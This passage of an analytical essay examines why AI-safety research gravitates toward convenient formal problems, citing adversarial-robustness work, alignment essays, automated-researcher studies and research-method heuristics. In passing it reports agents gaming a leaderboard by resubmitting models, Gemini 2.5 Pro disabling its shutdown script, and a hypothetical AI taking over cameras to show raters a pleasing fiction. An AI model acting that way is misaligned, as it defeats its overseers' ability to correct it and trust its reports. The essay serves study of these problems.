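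Sommer and Paxson argued that the borrowed methods were better suited to other jobs. Machine learning is good at recognizing more of what it has already seen, but these detectors had to find attacks that nobody had seen. Mistakes also matter more. Recommending the wrong book does a shop almost no harm, while an analyst has to investigate every false alarm. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day and ten are attacks. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,010 alarms, and only about one in a hundred is real. On a test set where half the connections are attacks, the same detector would be right 99.95% of the time.

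The perturbation problem suited deep learning's tools even better, because an attack works like training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the parameters. Attacking a malware detector also takes knowledge of file formats, since the altered program still has to run. Leike and colleagues openly made a similar choice, leaving several safety problems out of their gridworlds because those were harder to build.

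Trying familiar tools first is often sensible, and the same tools had worked on spam. Sommer and Paxson's diagnosis is an expert judgment, and it can't fully separate a poor fit between tool and problem from other obstacles, such as how little realistic traffic data network owners were willing to share.

### Shared datasets and leaderboards

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracked which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Research on most tasks concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, often borrowed from other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses in the sample. Researchers working on the perturbation problem likewise took their two favourite datasets, the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, from ordinary image recognition.

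Convenient formal problems attract individual researchers because they don't have to argue that progress matters, as when a new entry raised the record on the RobustBench leaderboard from 65.87% to 66.56%. Someone who builds a new test first has to persuade reviewers that the test is worth passing.

Concentrating on the same datasets also has benefits, because researchers can't compare two defences tested on different pictures. We also can't tell from the dataset counts whether researchers neglected anything better. Leaderboards can't have drawn researchers to this problem originally, because RobustBench appeared in 2020, two years after Gilmer and colleagues had cited seventy papers that treated robustness to restricted changes as security. The leaderboard may have kept researchers on the problem for longer.

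### What reviewers reward

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the way researchers judge one another's work makes it easier to write a convincing paper about an attack than about a defence. An attack only has to succeed once, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slower or less accurate.

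To measure the result, Zhang took 16 surveys of AI security and sorted the papers they cite into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates, there were 644 attacks and 518 defences. The balance varied greatly between conferences:

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Computer security | 1.95 (ACM CCS) to 3.50 (USENIX Security) |
| General AI and machine learning | 0.71 (AAAI) to 0.95 (ICLR) |
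| Computer vision | 4.64 (CVPR) to 17.00 (ECCV) |

As Zhang acknowledges, these figures reflect what survey writers chose to cite, not everything the field produced. The ratio of attacks to defences also depends heavily on which surveys are included. If a paper counts once for every survey that cites it, the 16 surveys contain 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one survey of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out one of certificates raises it to 1.92.

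The counts also can't show that reviewers prefer attacks, because they don't include rejected papers. If people submit three attacks for every defence, a conference that accepts both at the same rate will publish three attacks for every defence. Companies may also use defences they never publish. Zhang's claim that defences face a stricter standard is hard to reconcile with the work of Tramèr and colleagues, who broke all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences.

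Zhang doubts that a young field's need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them fully explains the gap. On that explanation, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. This is a fair objection, though new models kept appearing in those years and each one gave attackers something new to try.

To measure crowding out, sorting papers by whether anyone has compared their threat model with a real system may be more useful than sorting them into attacks and defences. A robustness certificate for a norm ball counts as a defence even if it has little to do with real attackers. Readers may also reward formality itself, as the reception of Turner's power-seeking theorems suggests.

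### Caveats that stay behind

The people who made the norm ball standard, including Carlini and Mądry, had mostly said what was wrong with it, and Goodfellow called it a toy game in his 2018 lecture. Many later papers continued to use the norm ball without repeating these warnings.

Kuhn gives a plausible reason. People learn a field by studying and practising with exemplary work, and only partly by learning explicit rules. They can agree that a piece of work succeeded but disagree about why, sometimes without noticing. A student who reruns a published attack finds the limit on pixel changes already set to 8/255. The student can run the code without learning that Goodfellow chose this kind of limit because images within it could be assumed to keep their original labels, so nobody had to relabel them.

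But the founders' message was mixed. Mądry and colleagues also wrote that secure networks were within reach, and Goodfellow gave his bluntest warning when the problem was already popular. Some later researchers probably knew the caveats well and thought the toy game worth playing. Sampling papers from each year and recording whether they mention the limits of the norm would give better evidence of this than a few prominent examples.

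### Did easy problems win in alignment?

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, and that easy problems have attracted more researchers than hard ones.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are newcomers with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check it. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy. Bob works on debate and gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field can fill up with people like Bob this way even if neither of them makes a mistake.

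Differences in dropout rates can strongly affect which problems researchers end up working on. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 80% of the first group leave but only 20% of the second. After two years, 4 people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one. The easy problem then has 94% of the remaining researchers, although equal numbers started on each.

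Wentworth also thinks that when people glimpse the hard part of a problem, they see nowhere to begin, turn to a simpler version within seconds, and justify the switch afterwards. Companies add a selection effect, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety permits it. Wentworth blames recruitment too. He thinks the student clubs that brought people into the field seldom attracted anyone as technically skilled as a physics postdoc, which is roughly the level he believes is needed to make progress on the hard parts.

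The essay assumes that easy work dominates and cites other writing for the argument. The flinching theory is especially hard to test because Wentworth treats any reason a researcher offers as a possible rationalization. Turner's account of retreating from the whole alignment problem to his theorems fits the theory closely. The history of research on debate fits less well, because researchers found a serious obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, and changed the formal problem to deal with it.

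One later reviewer thought that much of what the essay condemns is correct prioritization, because people should consider tractability, and that the essay is wrong about the technical background of trainees in one large research programme. This reviewer also repeated a point from the original discussion, that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. A second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought that researchers with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity. Wentworth allows that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

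### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, argued that work on the convenient problems may do harm even when it succeeds. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI until it is solved. They may release an AI without noticing that an illegible problem is still open.

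Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems, meaning those that leaders understand, in year 5 and the illegible ones in year 8. Leaders release the AI in year 5, three years too early. If more people join the legible work and finish it in year 3, leaders release the AI five years too early. If someone instead explains the illegible problems well enough for leaders to understand them, they wait until year 8 to release the AI. Wei Dai therefore thinks that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

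*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a separate list for people who asked for examples, ranges from flaws in particular alignment proposals to the possibility of influencing universes far larger than our own.

The most damaging reply disputes the assumption that leaders will wait for obvious faults to be fixed before releasing a system. One commenter noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders release systems with obvious faults, then fixing such a fault prevents harm without making the release happen sooner. The same commenter worried that legible problems might be the important ones, in which case the argument would move scarce talent away from them.

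Wei Dai anticipated another objection, from Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem first, because learning to align today's models may build the skills needed for later ones. A commenter who sympathized with the essay thought it had the wrong mechanism. In the commenter's view, progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and the main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others on the Alignment Forum said the idea wasn't new and pointed to a 2023 talk in which the researcher Buck Shlegeris asked how to improve the safety plan of a company that was already being as sensible as it could.

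Formalizing a problem is one of the best ways to make it legible. The norm ball did this for attacks on classifiers, and Turner's theorems did it for power-seeking. But leaders may then learn to recognize only the formal version, and a company that sees a good score on it may conclude that it has dealt with the original concern.

### When agents do the research

AI agents have made some measurable safety problems very cheap to work on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30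 minutes of training per attempt. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to perfection that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

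The agents' top methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents were much cheaper, not counting the graphics cards. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $960 for 48 hours, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

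Agents also tend to converge on the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a well-known earlier paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. It did no obvious harm here, since the agents sometimes switched when another method scored better, and runs that explored more widely did no better. About 2.4% of the attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

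The method doesn't work on failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, because the agents have nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test, but somebody would still have to discover the failure.

AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred, using 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give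 too much weight to how well each one answers it. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the best model had given a considered opinion, because the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had done very little reasoning. The human standard was also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. This disagreement also matters for Wentworth's selection model, because when experts can't agree on which proposals are good, tangible output may be the only thing that funders can agree on.

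*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested judgement by having agents read a research area's literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then comparing these with the papers people in the area published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people worked on than the concrete approaches they took. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests the agents weren't finding neglected opportunities. But the benchmark rewards matching what a community works on, even when the community is following a fashion. In 2016, for example, an agent would have needed to propose more work on the norm ball to get a perfect score.

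Cheap agents could make this worse. Someone who works on a benchmarked failure can now test 150 methods in two days, while a colleague on an unmeasured problem gets advice little better than chance. If employers and funders keep counting results, Bob's advantage over Alice will grow. If Wei Dai is right about how leaders decide, faster progress on the measurable failures also leaves less time for the others.

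Agents could instead free people for the rest of the work. A result that anyone can buy for $960 may stop earning much credit, as routine calculations did once computers could do them. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. This would be an improvement, because the perturbation problem most lacked work on deciding what to measure. It would still leave out problems for which nobody knows how to build a benchmark.

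The bias toward convenient formal problems will probably get stronger before it weakens, because agents are already cheap and funders and reviewers change their habits slowly. Funders could counter it by paying people only for work that agents couldn't do for a thousand dollars. They would then have to choose among the remaining proposals, and experienced researchers initially agreed on similar questions barely more often than they would have by chance.

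## When does a simplified problem help?

Funders who can't agree on which problems matter can still see which ones people are solving. Many researchers defend choosing problems this way, and they point to how AI itself developed. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was a larger GPT-2. GPT-2 was a version of the transformer, which researchers designed by adding a mechanism called attention to an older kind of network and then removing the older network. Hardly anyone who worked on the early steps could have said what they would lead to. On this view, people who can't yet see how to align a superhuman AI should start with what they can do, expect most of it to go unused, and keep checking whether the hard parts have become solvable.

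Defenders also argue that many "hard parts" are observations rather than problems someone could solve. For example, "We don't know what is going on inside a neural network" gives no criterion for what would count as an answer. Fermat's Last Theorem was extremely hard, but mathematicians always knew what a proof had to show. Somebody has to turn the observation into a problem with a similarly clear goal before anyone can make progress on it, and the first attempts will probably be too simple.

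Theorists also disagree about which parts are hard. When Wentworth complained that most of the field works on easy problems, one reviewer replied that every list of the hard ones is different. Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If most people are wrong about which problems are hard, a researcher who goes straight for the ones that seem hard may spend years on the wrong thing. The reviewer's example was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. The reviewer roughly guessed that it once took up 30% of alignment researchers' time.

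### Learning from a failure on paper

A simplified problem can also show quickly that a plan won't work. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes alternating between inventing a way to align AI and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. In one example, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks a plan they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan to quietly gather resources, take over the cameras and show people a pleasing fiction.

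Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen. He wanted a method that works in the worst case, so he looked for a better method whenever he could tell a story of failure that contradicted nothing he knew. Thinking up such a story is much faster than finding out how a method behaves in practice. His stories often involved absurdly simple AI systems, such as one that reasons by following a list of axioms. He argued that a technique that fails on simple thinking probably won't work on complex thinking, since he had seen no proposal that relied on complexity to succeed.

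The stories can be wrong too. In one, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. Christiano dropped this story after noticing that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But the difficulty the story illustrated came back when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still alien to people.

He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. He didn't expect a proof of safety, and thought that applied work would eventually need far more effort than theory. His main precedent was cryptography, where people began with stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. (One of these, semantic security, says roughly that an encrypted message tells an eavesdropper nothing useful about its contents.)

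The method leaves a lot to judgement, because a failure story can show that an approach needs changing but not whether it is worth repairing. This came up in the comments, in an exchange about amplification, an approach Christiano had worked on for years in which AI assistants help people evaluate an AI's work. The researcher Rohin Shah recalled an early objection that it was hard to see how amplification could produce good translations if the people involved knew only one of the languages. He asked when such a story becomes convincing enough to justify looking for another approach. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that he had probably always been able to tell one about amplification. But until mid-2017, he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes.

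Theory can also be too pessimistic. Theorists had known since 2020 that a dishonest debater can hide a false step where nobody can find it. But in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped weaker judges give more truthful answers. They wouldn't have run the experiment if they had treated this problem as decisive.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has since turned part of the worry into a formal problem. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is low enough. The plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, for goodness. The function can be slow and impractical, but someone has to define it, and preference theorists have found that very difficult.

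### Starting with the hardest part

Soares argued in 2022 that most alignment plans don't address what he considers the central difficulty, which is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations even when its good behaviour doesn't. If he is right, a plan could meet all its goals and still not make such an AI safe.

The short essay *Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives the general version of this advice. Suppose a plan needs solutions to A, B and C. Work on A is pleasant and gives quick feedback, while C may be impossible. If C can't be solved, the work on A is wasted. According to the essay, it is fine to start with A if that helps with C or shows whether C can be solved, but not if the aim is to avoid C. Both motives can lead to the same papers, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a researcher has.

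In the discussion, readers cited the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that a problem is important because you have a reasonable way to attack it, whatever its consequences. By that standard, C isn't important yet.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* shows that neither "easiest first" nor "hardest first" is always right. Suppose a project needs two tasks. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the first task fails, the researcher saves the time that the second would have taken:

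$$\text{easy first: } 0.1 \times 240 = 24 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{hard first: } 0.6 \times 30 = 18 \text{ minutes}$$

Starting with the easy task is better. But if the hard task took only 2 hours, starting with the easy one would save 12 minutes on average, and the order would reverse.

This assumes that a researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a task. If it can come to light at any moment, the right comparison is how often failures turn up per hour. For a task that takes T hours and succeeds with probability p, that rate is

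$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{T}$$

Steinhardt's rule is to start with the task that gives the most information per unit of time. This rate is about 0.21 for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now go first.

It is better still to look for a quick check on every part before finishing any of them. One such check is to build the system with a fake, perfect version of one component and see how well the whole system works. Researchers could have applied the same idea to the perturbation problem without building anything, by asking how much a perfect solution would help. A classifier immune to tiny pixel changes would probably have stopped few of the phishers who cropped or masked their images.

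Steinhardt also warns against reading too much into a failure. A researcher who tries an idea once and sees it fail may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. The failure is informative if the researcher works out why it happened, because the same reason may rule out a whole family of approaches.

The case for incremental progress also depends on whether parts of the problem can be solved separately. Suppose a solution has three steps, with ten options for each. If researchers can test each step separately, they have at most 30 options to try. If they can test only complete solutions, there are 1,000 combinations. Critics of incremental alignment research think alignment is closer to the second case. A method meant to become part of a larger solution has to fit that solution, and they say few researchers have tried to work out what this requires.

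Nobody designed attention to fit into ChatGPT, but language model researchers could tell which pieces to keep because they could measure how well a model predicted text at every step. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggested that deep learning succeeded by setting aside the attempt to understand thinking and improving measurable results instead. This history is a poor precedent for trying to understand AI systems, though it is encouraging for building capable ones.

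Some critics accept that a field could solve alignment by collecting easy results, but expect this to take far too long. So they disagree with defenders of this approach mostly about how much time is left.

### What a convenient result has to be worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what is at stake. Suppose a research group could get 5 results a year on a convenient problem or 0.3 a year on the real one, which is about one every three years. If each convenient result is worth a fraction r of a real one, the convenient problem contributes more when

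$$5r > 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad r > 0.06$$

A convenient result therefore needs to be worth only 6% of a real one. That threshold would be 1% if the real problem yielded one result in twenty years, and 20% if it yielded one a year. A critic who thinks a convenient result is worth nothing and a defender who thinks it is worth half a real one would disagree about where to work in all three cases, so their dispute is largely about how relevant convenient results are to the real problem.

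The sum assumes that results add up, but in the plan with parts A, B and C, solutions to A and B may be worth nothing without C. The sum also leaves out risk. If there is a 10% chance that the convenient results are as good as real ones and a 90% chance that they are worthless, r is 10% on average and the convenient problem comes out ahead. But if the results are worthless, they are worthless for everyone who worked on the problem, so a field that works only on it has a 90% chance of getting nothing. A field should therefore spread its effort across problems, even though a single group might reasonably take that risk.

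People seldom measure relevance, but Kang and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers allow a rough estimate. Training with a limit of 4 raised the score inside the l-infinity ball by 64.8 points and the average score against six other attacks by 28.3, or about 0.44 points outside the ball for each point inside. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 added another 17.0 points inside but lost 4.8 outside. Relevance was therefore substantial up to a limit of 4 and negative between 4 and 16. Researchers also designed the other six attacks, so these figures may be a poor guide to how classifiers fare against real attackers.

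Usually the only evidence on whether a simplified problem helps is opinion. Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers sometimes disagreed about a proposal because they differed on how well a technique would work, and sometimes because one of them had misread the text.

### Four tests

Four tests can make opinions about relevance more reliable, and researchers can apply most of them before they have put years into a problem.

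A simplified problem can help when solving it is necessary for solving the real one. Carlini and colleagues defended the norm ball on these grounds, and Christiano makes a similar argument about simple thinking. The argument works only if the real problem includes the simplified one as a special case.

A simplified problem is more useful if its solutions transfer to the real one. Nanda and colleagues choose their tasks with this in mind, and hold projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because such models can have quirks that larger ones don't share. A more direct check is to try a solution on something closer to the real problem, as Gilmer and colleagues did.

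**Would a real adversary or failure respect the formal problem's limits?** This was Gilmer and colleagues' main question about attackers, and it applies equally to accidents. Nanda's team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down while it was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model turned out to be confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the instructions said that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Neither the off-switch game nor the power-seeking theorems describe this kind of failure. This was one model in one situation, and a more capable model might resist shutdown for other reasons.

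A simplified problem is more likely to help if researchers decide in advance when to abandon it, because a convenient problem keeps producing results and there is never an obvious time to stop. Nanda and colleagues try to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. They advise anyone exploring freely to set a time limit in advance, and to extend it at most once if no useful task has emerged. They admit that this may miss some breakthroughs. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work they admire, explores more freely and finds such tasks useful mainly as a final check.

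The table applies the tests to five formal problems. The verdicts are judgements, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

| Formal problem | Necessary? | Transfers? | Limits respected? | Stopping rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation problem | Sometimes: only if attackers can adjust individual pixels | Partly: light training helped against other attacks, and heavier training undid some of the gain | No: phishers crop, mask and blur | No: its founders gave warnings but no end point |
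| Off-switch game | No: a separate shutdown module might also work | Unknown: the evidence is mostly theorems and small examples | No: a programming error can remove the incentive to defer | No: its authors listed wrong models as future work |
| Power theorems | No: people can test how trained systems react to shutdown | Doubtful: training doesn't pick goals at random | Unclear: trained systems may not compare outcomes as the theorems assume | No: Turner decided only later that he should have stopped |
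| Sparse autoencoders | Probably not: simple probes often do better, and Cammarata thinks most neurons are readable without them | Partly: they help with discovery more than detection | No: reconstruction loses information about unfamiliar kinds of harm | Not at first: DeepMind's team set time limits later |
| Debate | No: other ways of supervising AI might work | Partly: it has helped weaker judges in experiments | Unclear: an AI might deliberately avoid its best arguments | Partly: the safety case names claims that could fail, but no deadline |

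The stopping rule is the easiest of the four to satisfy, since it takes one paragraph in the first paper. None of the five problems had a complete stopping rule at the start.

Failing a test isn't always a reason to abandon a simplified problem. Cryptographers' early definitions of security would have failed the third test, but extending them worked much better than abandoning them would have. Researchers working on debate also changed their protocol. The perturbation problem would have been just as easy to change, because Mądry and colleagues' formula works with any set of allowed inputs, but most researchers kept using a ball of small perturbations around the original input.
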